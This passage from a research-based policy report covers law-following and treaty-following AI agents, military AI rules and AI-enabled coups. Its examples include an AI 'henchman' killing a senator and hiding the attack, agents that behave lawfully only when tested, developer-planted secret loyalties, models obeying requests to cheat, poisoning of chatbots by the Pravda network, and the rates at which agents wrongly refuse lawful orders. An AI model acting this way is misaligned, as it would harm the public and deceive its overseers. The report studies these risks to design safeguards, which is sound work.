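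An autonomous weapon that used Claude would have had to pass this review even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", so there is good reason to doubt that the company's restriction was the only safeguard against Claude being used in an unsafe weapon. The reviewers assess reliability directly and can see classified information that a supplier cannot.

But the review is not independent. One of the three officials who approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Michael held while pressing Anthropic to drop its restrictions. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and the public seldom learns what the reviewers decided. The directive also does not cover cyber tools, surveillance, or software that only recommends targets, so it would not have addressed Anthropic's second concern.

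The 2023 text still appears to be in force, but it is department policy, so the Pentagon can revise it without asking Congress. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause and promised "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" about responsible AI. His department is unlikely to add many restrictions beyond what the law requires.

### Limits set by Congress

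An "all lawful uses" clause makes legislation more important. If the contract contains no other restrictions, only the law limits how the Pentagon can use the AI system, and every new prohibition Congress enacts applies to every such contract. A supplier doesn't have to secure the prohibition through negotiation, and the Pentagon can't complain that a private firm imposed it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would use this power. It would require human supervision of military AI, the ability to shut systems down, and record-keeping. It would also prohibit AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. A committee's text has no legal force until both chambers agree on a common version and the president signs it. It is unclear whether the final act kept these provisions.

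If they did, they would fill some of the gaps in the other arrangements. The records would restore some of the traceability that the Geneva elements dropped. A requirement that systems can be shut down would let officers take a decision back, although it would help little with a weapon that acts in seconds. A nuclear ban would be stronger than section 1638, which is only a statement of policy, but it too would not cover the warnings that reach a president.

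Supervision is the hardest of these duties to draft well. An officer with 20 seconds for each target is supervising in some sense, so a statute would have to specify how much time and information she needs, or leave that decision to the department it is supposed to restrain.

Enforcement would also be difficult. Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and cut off funding, but much military AI is secret, and a civilian abroad harmed by a breach would struggle to sue in a US court. A supplier might notice a breach, but Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts to Claude. Congress would therefore depend heavily on the Pentagon's own records and on insiders willing to report problems. The Vanguard USA mentions a separate Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which might give lawmakers another source of information.

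### When a safeguard counts as a defect

Anthropic's two restrictions on military use were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the Pentagon's systems. The D.C. Circuit nevertheless upheld the exclusion, largely because Anthropic could train its models to follow such terms. That reasoning would apply even more strongly to a model already trained to refuse an order.

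The concern makes sense from a commander's position. Even when a model refuses an order as its developer intended, the officer who gave the order has equipment that did not do what she needed, and she may not be able to tell whether the cause was a deliberate rule, a misunderstanding or an ordinary fault. Training is also imprecise, so a model that learns to refuse unlawful attacks will probably refuse some lawful ones. The government can therefore object to a safeguard even if it accepts the principle behind it.

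The ruling matters for any proposal to make AI safe with built-in limits, including limits taken from law instead of company policy. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, good motives do not protect the supplier. A company that openly describes what its model will refuse may be supplying evidence for its own exclusion, while one that keeps quiet or trains no refusals is safer commercially. Under the ruling, a secretary may reasonably treat a safeguard as a security risk if it could interfere with military operations, though not every safeguard is classified as one. The full court may yet narrow the ruling.

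A government could make built-in limits more acceptable by choosing them itself. The contract could list the orders a model must refuse, and the Pentagon could measure how often the model wrongly refused lawful orders before relying on it, so that officers would know what to expect. Congress could go further and require certain refusals by statute, which would make a model without them defective.

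The remaining difficulty is who can remove the limit. If the defence secretary can have it trained out of the next version, the limit will prevent mistakes and restrain junior officers, but not restrain him. If only the supplier can remove it, he can raise the same objection he made to Anthropic. A limit that binds the government's own leaders would probably need the backing of a body they do not control, such as a legislature, a court or the other parties to a treaty.

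## AI agents built to refuse unlawful orders

In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the company chose the limits on its AI models, but such limits could instead come from enacted law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should serve their principals but refuse to break the law for them. They think the case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and for the central parts of constitutional and criminal law. They worry much less about minor rules, such as the ban on jaywalking.

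### Law-following agents and AI henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast a law-following agent with an "AI henchman", whose loyalty to its principal is not limited by the law. A henchman breaks the law whenever it expects the benefit to its principal to outweigh the risk of legal penalties.

An AI henchman may obey the law most of the time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. Its good behaviour in routine work is therefore weak evidence of how it would act when a crime was profitable and unlikely to be noticed. It would also be a safer accomplice than a person, because it would not testify against its principal for a lighter sentence and the principal might be able to erase its memory.

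In a fictional example from the article, set in 2032, a US president is losing an election to a senator. She secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill him because she would do better against his running mate. The agents look up his travel plans, hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, imitating the code of foreign hackers to hide who did it. Human soldiers would have had a legal duty to disobey this order, and one of them might have refused or told a journalist.

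### Why obedient agents could make tyranny easier

The argument for building in refusals has five steps:

1. A leader who wants to rule unlawfully needs soldiers, police and civil servants to carry out his orders.
2. Some of them will refuse, out of conscience or fear of punishment, and a leader who expects this may never try.
3. Governments may replace many of these people with AI agents.
4. An agent that is merely loyal will not refuse, and it has no fear of prison.
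5. Replacing the people therefore removes a safeguard against tyranny, unless the agents will also refuse.

The second step has some historical support. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. But officials also go along with unlawful schemes, as many did with Robodebt, so human refusal is an unreliable safeguard. It works best against plots that need many separate groups to cooperate.

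AI agents weaken this safeguard even if each is as likely as a person to refuse, because copies of one model tend to behave alike. If a plot needs 20 army units and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 take part is about 12% (0.9^20). If copies of one model replace the units and always give the same answer, the chance is 90%. Real units influence one another, so 12% is probably too low. Still, a model would have to refuse far more reliably than a typical unit to give the same protection.

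Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, apply similar reasoning to future AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as strategic planning, weapons development and cyber offence. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The three risks they identify are that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, that someone could give AI systems secret loyalties, and that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

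Law-following design directly addresses the first risk. It helps against secret loyalties only if tests can find them, and it may do little about exclusive access, because people who control the only copy of a powerful model might retrain it to stop refusing. Davidson and colleagues therefore also recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most advanced ones with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent suppliers.

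### An experiment on requests to cheat

Some experimental evidence suggests that machines are more compliant than people. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct machine agents to do tasks in which cheating paid. Researchers often study honesty by paying people according to the die roll they report, so someone who rolls a two gains by reporting a six.

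People asked for more cheating when they could get a dishonest result without telling the machine exactly what to do, either by training it on examples (supervised learning) or by setting it a general goal. This happened whether they chose to delegate the task or had to.

Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language for large language models or human agents. They did not always ask the models to cheat more than they asked the humans, but the models were far more likely to obey when told to cheat fully. Adding an explicit prohibition specific to the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

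An experiment on cheating for money is better evidence about everyday abuses, such as an official who wants a false entry in a benefits file, than about coups. Developers train models hardest against the gravest harms, so a model that helps with a small fraud may still refuse to help with a murder.

The finding about general goals may matter more for governments. A president could tell an agent to "secure a good result in the northern districts" and let it choose the method, and the agent might break the law without being ordered to. A law-following agent would have to reject unlawful means as well as unlawful orders.

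### Why punishment afterwards may not be enough

A government could instead let its agents act, then punish whoever is responsible for any crime. O'Keefe and colleagues use a prison example to show why this might fail. A prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden punishes him for a disrespectful remark by forging a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. In the United States he can sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights, but the state will probably pay the damages.

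If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue it, because it is not a legal person. He cannot sue the medical staff either, because the agent deceived them. Some states are also immune from suit, and there, replacing the official with software leaves him with no remedy.

A legislature could fix part of this by letting victims sue the government directly. But the damages would come from public funds, so they might not deter the officials who control the agent. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises a meeting of more than 40 scholars in Cambridge. The participants disagreed about whether liability would be enough to restrain private companies, but few disputed that it would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials.

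O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents before giving them sensitive work, and to deploy only those that reach a minimum score for following the law. They also suggest that courts could set aside directives from AI henchmen, and that the government's own agents could refuse to deal with uncertified agents. Chip makers might also design hardware that runs only certified agents.

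A simpler safeguard would be to keep AI agents out of government. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that this is wise, because agents could improve public services, regulators may need AI to supervise other AI, and rival states may adopt agents anyway. These are good reasons to use agents in some government posts, but not in all of them. A state could use agents to process tax returns and still keep people in the posts that plotters would need to carry out a coup, such as the command of troops.

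### A disputed order to delay an election

A leader who wants to stay in power is more likely to give an order with some legal argument behind it than a plainly illegal one, such as an order to murder a rival.

In a hypothetical republic, the constitution requires a presidential election by 1 November. An emergency statute lets the president suspend "public activities that endanger life" for up to 60 days. On 28 October there is serious flooding, and the president is behind in the polls. She orders the AI agent that administers elections to postpone the vote until late December. Her lawyers argue that voting is a public activity. Her opponents reply that a statute cannot change a date set by the constitution. No court has decided the question.

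An agent built to obey cancels the vote within minutes, telling polling stations to stay closed and informing the voters. If a court rules three weeks later that the order was unlawful, the constitutional date will already have passed. The court can order a new election, but the president will still be in office while the country prepares for it.

An agent built to refuse any order it considers unlawful decides that the constitution probably prevails, tells the president so, and continues to prepare for the vote. This protects the election if the agent is right, but if it is wrong, people in flooded districts may be unable to vote, and software will have overruled an elected president on a legal question that lawyers disagree about.

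The third agent refers the dispute to a court. It drafts the cancellation notices without sending them, continues its preparations, and notifies the court and the electoral commission. It then follows the ruling.

| Design | If the order is lawful | If the order is unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The vote moves to December | The constitutional date passes before a court can act |
| Refuse | The vote goes ahead during the floods | The vote goes ahead on time |
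| Refer to a court | The vote moves if the court rules by 1 November | The vote goes ahead on time |

Referral gives the best results here, but it depends on institutions outside the agent. The law must let somebody bring the case, and judges must be able to decide it in three days. The agent also needs a rule for what to do if they miss that deadline. The president can win by delaying the case if the agent must obey her until the court rules, but she gains nothing from delay if it must continue preparing for the vote. She must also be unable to replace the agent with a more obedient one while the case is pending.

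If no court can rule in time, the agent has to weigh the harm of obeying an unlawful order (U) against the harm of refusing a lawful one (L). If p is the probability that the order is lawful, refusing causes less expected harm when (1 − p) × U is greater than p × L, which means when p is less than U ÷ (U + L). If delaying the vote illegally would be nine times as harmful as holding it during the floods, the agent should refuse unless it is at least 90% sure that the order is lawful. Choosing the number nine is a political judgment, which a legislature has a better claim to make than the agent's developer. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

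*AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future, suggests that military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis and leave it to the human military. That might work for armed drones that the president wants to send to polling stations, but not for the agent that administers the election, because there would be no vote if that agent did nothing.

### Law, company documents and public input

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a more legitimate alignment target than values chosen by a developer. In a democracy, elected representatives make the law and courts can check it against the constitution. People mostly agree on where to find the law, and its requirements are usually clearer than those of a moral principle. When people disagree about what the law means, a court can decide.

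A developer's model constitution has none of these advantages. In early 2024, many people accused Google of building its employees' politics into its Gemini image generator, which had depicted German soldiers from 1943 as racially diverse. Google said it had not intended this result, but the public had no say in the rules that produced it, and no court could review them.

A developer can address problems that the law does not yet cover, such as the lawful forms of mass surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. An agent that followed only the law would have no reason to refuse to help with such surveillance. A developer can also tell its model to resist seizures of power that are formally legal. In the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model not to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

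A third possibility is to ask the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI model and vote on one another's proposals. About half the ideas in the resulting document also appeared in Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each document and found that the model trained on the public's document showed less social bias in tests and was about as capable as the other.

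Public input of this kind makes a document more representative but does not give it the authority of law. The participants held no public office, Anthropic's researchers turned their proposals into training material, and nobody could appeal to a court about what the document meant. Public input might work best for questions the law leaves open, such as how an agent should discuss a contested political issue.

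These sources can also be combined. In early 2025, OpenAI already required its models to comply with applicable laws, and Anthropic's principles steered Claude away from illegal activity. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that law should be the only constraint. But for an agent with government power, the case for putting law first is stronger than for any other constraint, because the officials the agent replaces already have to obey the law.

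### Uncertain laws and bad laws

An agent can follow the law only if it can work out what the law requires. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, applied legal rules correctly in 82.2% of cases on a test called LegalBench. The language models in that study recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. Newer models do better. OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in 2025, according to the workshop proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues. But exams are graded against a marking scheme, which the disputed election order did not have.

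An agent that relied only on its own reading of the law might reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict how a court would rule, as US federal judges do when they apply state law on a point the state's courts have not settled. The prediction would have to ignore improper influences, so the agent could not treat a crime as legal just because the judge takes bribes. This method works poorly for rules that bind the executive but seldom reach a court.

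Developers would also have to choose a method of interpretation. Human judges disagree about whether to follow a statute's literal words or its purpose, but a government that used one model everywhere would apply the same method in every case.

The best reply is that an agent does not have to resolve every hard case. It could refuse clearly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to people with the authority to decide. This would stop the killing of the senator, but it would be less effective against a leader whose lawyers can make almost any order look doubtful.

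An agent that understands the law perfectly may still enforce bad laws. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery, and many Americans defied it. A law-following agent would not have refused an order to enforce it. A leader can also change the law before giving an order that would have been unlawful. In March 1933, after many opposition members had been arrested or intimidated, the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to pass laws without parliament's consent.

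O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that some immoral acts are legal and that the law sometimes requires others. An agent that put the constitution above ordinary statutes would refuse some orders to commit such acts, but not if the constitution itself allowed them. Governments could add moral limits, or keep human officials in posts where conscience matters most.

Even good laws can become oppressive if agents enforce them perfectly. The workshop participants discussed what would happen if software checked the whole internet for breaches of European privacy law. Rules that authorities seldom enforce might then be enforced against everyone, which their drafters may never have intended. Lawmakers can require agents to refuse to commit crimes without also requiring them to report every minor offence they see.

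### Who interprets the law for the agent

In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually leaves this to the Justice Department's lawyers. If an AI agent had to accept those interpretations, a president could make it obey an unlawful order by first having a lawyer declare the order lawful. But an act of Congress that let the agent reject them might interfere with the president's constitutional authority. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open.

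Congress could reduce the problem by requiring agents to follow court rulings over the executive's opinions, and to refer to a court any opinion that would remove a limit on the president's power. But this could give judges too much power. If one district judge could change how every government AI agent interpreted a statute, a single mistake would spread through the administration at once, and politicians would have more reason to pressure that judge. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. These questions would be even harder to settle for an agent that follows a treaty.

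### Refusals that paralyse the state

O'Keefe and colleagues think the most significant objection may be that legal tests would slow the government's adoption of AI. Once deployed, the agents would also wrongly refuse some lawful orders. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the model refused 85% to 99% of the requests that broke its rules, but complied with only 71% to 85% of those that did not. Tests like these tend to include many harmless requests that look suspicious, so a ministry would probably see fewer wrongful refusals in ordinary work.

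Even an accurate agent could refuse more lawful orders than unlawful ones. Suppose officials give an agent a million orders, 1,000 of them unlawful, and it refuses 99% of the unlawful orders and 1% of the lawful ones. It correctly refuses 990 orders and wrongly refuses 9,990, so about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. Officials would soon expect any refusal to be a mistake and look for a way around it.

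The workshop participants shared the Pentagon's concern that a weapon's wrongful refusal could endanger the troops relying on it.

A government could limit mandatory refusals to a short list of grave acts, such as killing civilians, detaining political opponents or cancelling elections, and give officials a quick way to appeal a refusal. The president's staff should not hear these appeals, since they could approve the orders the list is meant to stop. An independent judge would be a better check, but may take too long in an emergency.

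### Responsibility and hidden loyalties

O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", with legal duties but not necessarily rights. Some workshop participants feared that this would draw attention away from the companies that build the agents. Others thought that a fair hearing on whether an agent had broken the law might require giving it some rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal. A government could avoid many of these problems by placing the duty on people, for instance by making it an offence to deploy an agent that had not passed the tests.

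Some participants preferred to build on fiduciary law, which requires people such as trustees to act in someone else's interests. An agent might then owe duties to the public as well as to the official who directs it. It could consider more than an order's legality, but it would also have to decide what the public's interests were, which is usually the job of elected politicians.

A developer could also sell an agent that refuses unlawful orders from everyone except the developer. It would pass the government's tests and behave well for years, until someone gave it a secret instruction. A government that replaced its officials with such agents would be protected from unlawful orders by its own leaders, but it would depend on the company that built the agents.

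An agent might also deceive its testers without anyone planning it. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns that law-following requirements may reward agents for appearing lawful. An agent that could recognise a test might refuse illegal orders only during the test, however hard the test was.

Testers could disguise tests as ordinary work, and monitors could keep checking agents after deployment. Buying from several independent suppliers would make it less likely that all the agents shared a hidden loyalty, although suppliers with similar training methods may produce agents with similar faults. Auditors would also need access to the training process, where someone could have planted a secret loyalty, and should not report to the leaders the agents are supposed to restrain.

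## AI agents built to obey treaties

A government can retrain the AI agents it controls, so a limit that binds its leaders may need the backing of other states. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes agents that follow their government's instructions but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. The proposal extends the domestic idea of agents that refuse unlawful orders, but its main purpose is to help states trust each other's promises. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider current agents too unreliable for this, so the proposal concerns more capable ones that they expect in the near to medium term.

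### The commitment problem

A state acts only through agents, whether soldiers, officials or software, so its promises are worth little unless it can show that those agents will keep them. O'Keefe made this argument in *Law-Following AI 3*, using an example of two companies. X and Y lead the race to build advanced AI, and they consider sharing the profits so that neither has a reason to skimp on safety. X worries that Y will build an agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. That agent could secretly earn money through another agent and send it directly to Y's shareholders. Since the money would never pass through Y, X would struggle to recover its share even if it discovered the scheme. X therefore turns down a deal that would have benefited both companies.

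Suppose two states, Northland and Southland, are negotiating a treaty to keep AI agents out of each other's power-grid controls, and each must decide whether to trust the other to comply. Southland gains 1 unit of security if both sides comply and loses 4 if it complies while Northland cheats. If p is the probability that Northland complies, signing is worthwhile for Southland only if p > 4(1 − p), so p must be above 80%. Even if Northland sincerely intends to comply, it may fail to persuade Southland that the probability is that high.

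AI agents make it harder to tell whether a government meant to break a treaty, because an agent may break one on its government's behalf without being ordered to. Suppose one of Northland's agents enters Southland's grid controls, and Northland's leaders truthfully reply that they never asked for this. Southland cannot tell whether they are lying, and it will probably assume that they are, since Northland benefits either way. As Maas and Olasunkanmi point out, deniability therefore also harms honest governments, because they cannot prove that they meant to comply.

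Soldiers and officials also break treaties on their own initiative, but fear of travel bans, frozen assets or an international trial deters some of them. An AI agent has no such fears, and it may be better at hiding what it did and for whom.

States usually deal with mistrust through inspections. But inspectors who watch everything a government's AI agents do will also learn its secrets, and governments have rejected arms-control agreements for this reason. If the agents refuse to breach the treaty, inspectors can concentrate on how the government built them and need to see less of their daily work.

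The same design might help with promises about the distant future. A country that lags in AI might accept its position in exchange for a share of the later benefits, but it has reason to fear that the leading country will stop sharing them once its lead is large. A country might also agree not to develop military AI in return for security assurances from states that do develop it. *Law-Following AI 3* compares such an agreement to Ukraine's decision to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances that Russia later violated.

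### What the treaty would contain

An AI-guiding treaty is the text that the agents follow, together with the institutions that support it. It could look like any other treaty, with definitions, obligations, a procedure for disputes and a withdrawal clause. States could include far more detail than usual, because an agent can search a very long text quickly. They might write separate rules for particular military bases, undersea cables or data centres, or rules that take effect only if a certain technology appears. The extra detail can close gaps, but negotiators have to agree on all of it, and a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions.

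Only states would be parties to the treaty. The domestic proposal gives legal duties to the agent itself, whereas Maas and Olasunkanmi treat the treaty text as a technical limit on what the agent does. The agent has to base its decisions on whether an action is lawful, not on the penalty its government would face, because an agent that considered only the penalty could still break the treaty on its government's behalf.

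The parties would also have to decide which agents the treaty covers. If it covers only the agents of Northland's army, the government can give the forbidden task to its energy ministry's agents. If it covers every agent in the country, Northland also has to regulate private companies. The proposal concentrates on agents that states deploy and mostly leaves private ones for later work.

AI agents could also be built to obey a text that isn't legally binding. For example, two governments could sign a political declaration and build their agents to treat it as strict law. This could give some force to non-binding promises such as the US declaration on military AI.

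AI agents can follow some treaty rules more easily than others. An agent can often tell whether it is about to log in to a grid controller. It would have much more trouble applying the humanitarian rule that civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. O'Keefe and colleagues note in their workshop report that states often regard the scope of that rule as "undefined and largely undefinable". Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained on data that include the norms of humanitarian law, but this training does not show that the model can apply them. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore begin with new treaties written for AI agents, and argue that if the idea fails there, it will probably fail for older treaties too.

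### One order, step by step

Suppose Northland and Southland agree on this article:

> Article 4. (1) A Party shall not use an AI agent to gain access to any system that controls another Party's electricity grid. (2) This Article does not restrict the defence of a Party's own networks.

Northland's defence ministry then orders an agent to "map Southland's power grid for defence". The two grids share cables, so a failure in Southland could cause blackouts in Northland. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe a decision loop in which the agent writes out its legal reasoning before it accepts a goal or takes an action. Applied to this order, the loop has six steps:

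1. Spot the issue. The goal is not obviously illegal, since anyone can draw a map from public sources. But the agent's plan also includes sending test messages to the grid operator's computers to see which of them reply, and logging in to a control system with a stolen password.
2. Find the provision. Article 4 covers grid controls, and its second paragraph mentions defence.
3. Interpret it. Logging in is plainly "access". A test message might be, although the agent would remain outside the system. The exception covers the defence of Northland's "own networks", so the words "for defence" in the order do not justify entering Southland's.
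4. Estimate the chance of a breach for each action.
5. Compare that chance with the legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept, which in this example is 5%.
6. Act or refuse, and suggest a lawful alternative where there is one.

| Planned action | Estimated chance of breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Study public maps, satellite images and company reports | 1% | The agent proceeds |
| Send test messages to the operator's computers | 30% | The agent refuses |
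| Log in with a stolen password | 98% | The agent refuses |

The agent delivers a map based on public sources and explains what it left out. It could also suggest that the ministry ask Southland for data on the shared cables.

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk. If an AI agent takes 50 actions, each with an independent 4% chance of breaching the treaty, the chance of at least one breach is about 87% (1 − 0.96^50). The chance would be lower if all 50 actions depended on the same legal question, because the agent would be right or wrong about all of them together. Even so, the treaty would need to limit the risk of a whole operation as well as of each action.

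Dividing the work among several agents creates a related problem. One agent could list the substations, another could find the names of their engineers, and a third could write a convincing email asking for a password. Together they would be preparing a break-in, yet each might correctly conclude that its own task is legal, or that any breach would be another agent's fault. A person or another agent therefore has to assess the whole plan.

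### A thousand mistakes a day

A long legal analysis before every action would take too much computing power. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents could reserve it for doubtful cases, much as most people consult a lawyer only when something seems risky. Agents could also reuse stored reasoning from similar cases or consult another agent that specialises in the treaty. The risk with these shortcuts is that an agent will not analyse a legal problem it fails to notice.

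Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes if it made enough decisions. With an error rate of 0.1%, a million legal judgments a day would include 1,000 wrong ones. A state could plausibly reach that volume. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions per agent each year, and at 100,000 a year, about 3,650 agents would make a million decisions a day.

Most of these mistakes would be trivial, and some would be refusals of lawful actions. Suppose 1 judgment in 1,000 concerns something as serious as a power grid, and these judgments are wrong as often as the rest. The state's agents would then make about one serious mistake a day. If half of those were wrongful refusals, a serious breach would still happen about every two days. The mistakes might also come in clusters, since copies of one model would tend to make the same ones.

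Northland could have lawyers approve every serious action. If there were 1,000 serious judgments a day and each took ten minutes to review, this would take about 21 lawyers working eight-hour shifts, which a government could easily afford. But the lawyers would see only the cases that the agents recognised as serious.

Southland would see only the breaches, and an honest mistake can look just like a deniable attack, so the parties would need a procedure for reporting errors, handing over the agent's records and repairing the damage.

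### Whose act it is

If Northland's agent enters Southland's grid controls despite its training, Southland will want to hold Northland responsible. Since only states have obligations under the treaty, Southland must first establish attribution, meaning that the agent's act counts as Northland's. If it does not, and the agent is not a legal person, nobody has broken the treaty.

The rules on attribution are in the Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but states and courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law. Attribution under the articles depends on the link between the state and whoever acted, and does not require the state to have intended the act. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider several ways of applying them to AI agents:

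| Article | Conduct that counts as the state's | How it could apply to an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | That of its organs, such as an army or ministry | The law names the agent as an organ, or the agent depends completely on the state |
| 5 | That of others whom the law empowers to use governmental authority | The law gives the agent an official function |
| 7 | That of organs and empowered entities, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions | The agent enters the grid although its orders forbade it |
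| 8 | That of people acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | Officials prompt the agent and can stop it |
| 11 | That which the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | The state accepts the agent's acts, perhaps in the treaty itself |

The test of complete dependence comes from a 1986 case in which the International Court of Justice considered whether the United States was responsible for the acts of rebels it supported in Nicaragua. The rebels did not meet the test. An AI agent might meet it more easily, because it stops working as soon as it loses its computing capacity. But many governments rent that capacity from private companies, so an agent may depend on a cloud provider as much as on the state.

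Article 8 is harder to apply to an agent that has gone out of control. Courts ask whether the state had "effective control" of the operation, and it seems odd to say that Northland controlled an agent that ignored its orders. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that a state controls a militia mainly by threatening to withdraw its support, whereas it can switch an AI agent off. This distinction is reasonable when an operation lasts for days, but less convincing when an intrusion takes seconds and officials learn of it afterwards. Article 7 would resolve the question more clearly, but it applies only to organs and empowered entities, so Southland has good reason to want the treaty to classify Northland's agents as one or the other.

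The Commission's commentary describes an act of state as involving "some action or omission by a human being or group". Some lawyers conclude that software cannot be an agent of the state under present law. Maas and Olasunkanmi read the phrase more loosely. They argue that people deploy, configure and prompt the AI agent, and that the commentary does not require people to perform every part of the act.

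### Why not make the agent a legal person

Some scholars propose solving the problem by giving AI agents their own legal personality. Maas and Olasunkanmi reject this at both the international and national levels.

International law has given some rights or duties to international organisations, individuals and armed groups, so nothing strictly prevents states from adding AI agents. But it generally does not treat even companies as international legal persons, and the case for software is weaker. Legal personality would also defeat the purpose of the treaty by separating the agent from its government. Northland could then refer Southland's complaints to its agent, which has no territory, budget or reputation to lose.

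Legal personality under national law is more feasible, since various countries have granted it to ships, temples and idols. It might help investigators if governments had to register each agent. But legal personality is unnecessary, because the Commission's articles can attribute conduct to a state whether or not the entity that acted has separate legal status. A new liability treaty, like the one that covers damage from space objects, would also work but could take many years to negotiate.

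The simplest solution is a clause stating that the acts of any AI agent a party deploys are the acts of that party. This would also close a loophole in which an agent could reason that Article 4 does not apply to it because it never signed the treaty, is not a legal person and is not an official of a state that signed it. Private citizens can similarly argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) binds governments and not them.

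States already have a duty of due diligence that covers privately operated agents. They must take reasonable care that people under their jurisdiction do not seriously harm other countries. If a company in Northland sends an agent into Southland's grid, Northland may have breached this duty by failing to prevent the intrusion, even though the act was not its own. But Southland would have to prove that Northland did not take reasonable care, which is harder than proving that the intrusion happened.

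### How an agent should read a treaty

The usual rules for interpreting treaties are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. It has 116 parties, and the US State Department treats it as customary law although the United States never ratified it. Article 31 starts from the "ordinary meaning" of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. An interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties, their later practice in applying the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law. Under Article 32, if the meaning is still ambiguous or the result would be absurd, the interpreter can consult the records of the negotiations and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty.

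The test messages in the grid example show how these sources can conflict. The messages seem lawful under the ordinary meaning of "access", since someone who knocks on a door has not gained access to the house. But if the preamble states that the treaty's purpose is to prevent preparations for blackouts, a systematic search for weak points looks like a breach. If both countries have sent such messages for years without protest, that practice suggests that they accept them. The agent might also find that the negotiators deleted the word "scanning" from an early draft, which could mean either that they wanted to allow it or that they thought "access" already covered it.

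Maas and Olasunkanmi think AI agents could apply the legal method, but expect trouble with the evidence. Records of negotiations are often scattered, and sometimes closed to the public. Hostile governments could also plant false evidence. Studies in 2025 found that the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, was publishing up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated its false claims at least 33% of the time. A similar campaign could invent years of state practice supporting one reading of Article 4. The parties could reduce this risk by having their agents accept evidence only from a shared register of authenticated documents.

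Language could cause further differences. If the treaty has official versions in two languages, each country's agents might rely on that country's version. In Touchent's war game, one model launched nuclear weapons far more often in English than in Japanese, which gives some reason to check that agents reach the same conclusions in both languages.

### When each side's agents read it differently

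Two agents can follow the Vienna Convention carefully and still disagree about what a treaty requires. A neutral judge looks for the best interpretation, whereas a foreign ministry's lawyers often look for a defensible one that suits their government. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that ignored national interests when choosing among defensible readings. If Northland's agents judged test messages lawful and Southland's judged them unlawful, only Southland would refrain from sending them. The parties might tolerate small differences of this kind, but probably not one that left one side's grid more exposed.

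A better solution is for the parties to settle more of the questions jointly. The Vienna Convention lets parties give a term a special meaning, so the treaty could define "access" to include test messages. For questions that nobody foresaw, the parties could create a joint tribunal and have all their agents follow its rulings. The tribunal could rule on hypothetical cases before any real dispute arose, which would give the agents examples to apply.

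An agent may have to decide before a tribunal can rule. In that case it could use a rule that *Law-Following AI 3* proposes for its two companies, whose agents follow the more restrictive reading if the agreement is ambiguous. Northland's agent would then send no test messages until the tribunal approved them. This protects the other party, but the rule would be dangerous where inaction causes harm, for instance if the agent needed to respond to an attack under way.

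States may also resent a tribunal that moves too far from what they intended. The World Trade Organization's appeals body gained a larger role in interpreting trade law than the founding treaty had formally given it. The United States objected to how the body used its powers and blocked new appointments, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear appeals. If a joint tribunal similarly stopped working, the agents would still have its old rulings but could not get new ones.

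Maas and Olasunkanmi also suggest that agents could treat the conduct of other treaty-following agents as evidence of how the parties apply the treaty. This would encourage both sides' agents to converge on one reading. However, if the agents started with a mistaken reading, each decision would add to the evidence for it, so the tribunal would need the power to correct an established practice.

### How well models reason about international law

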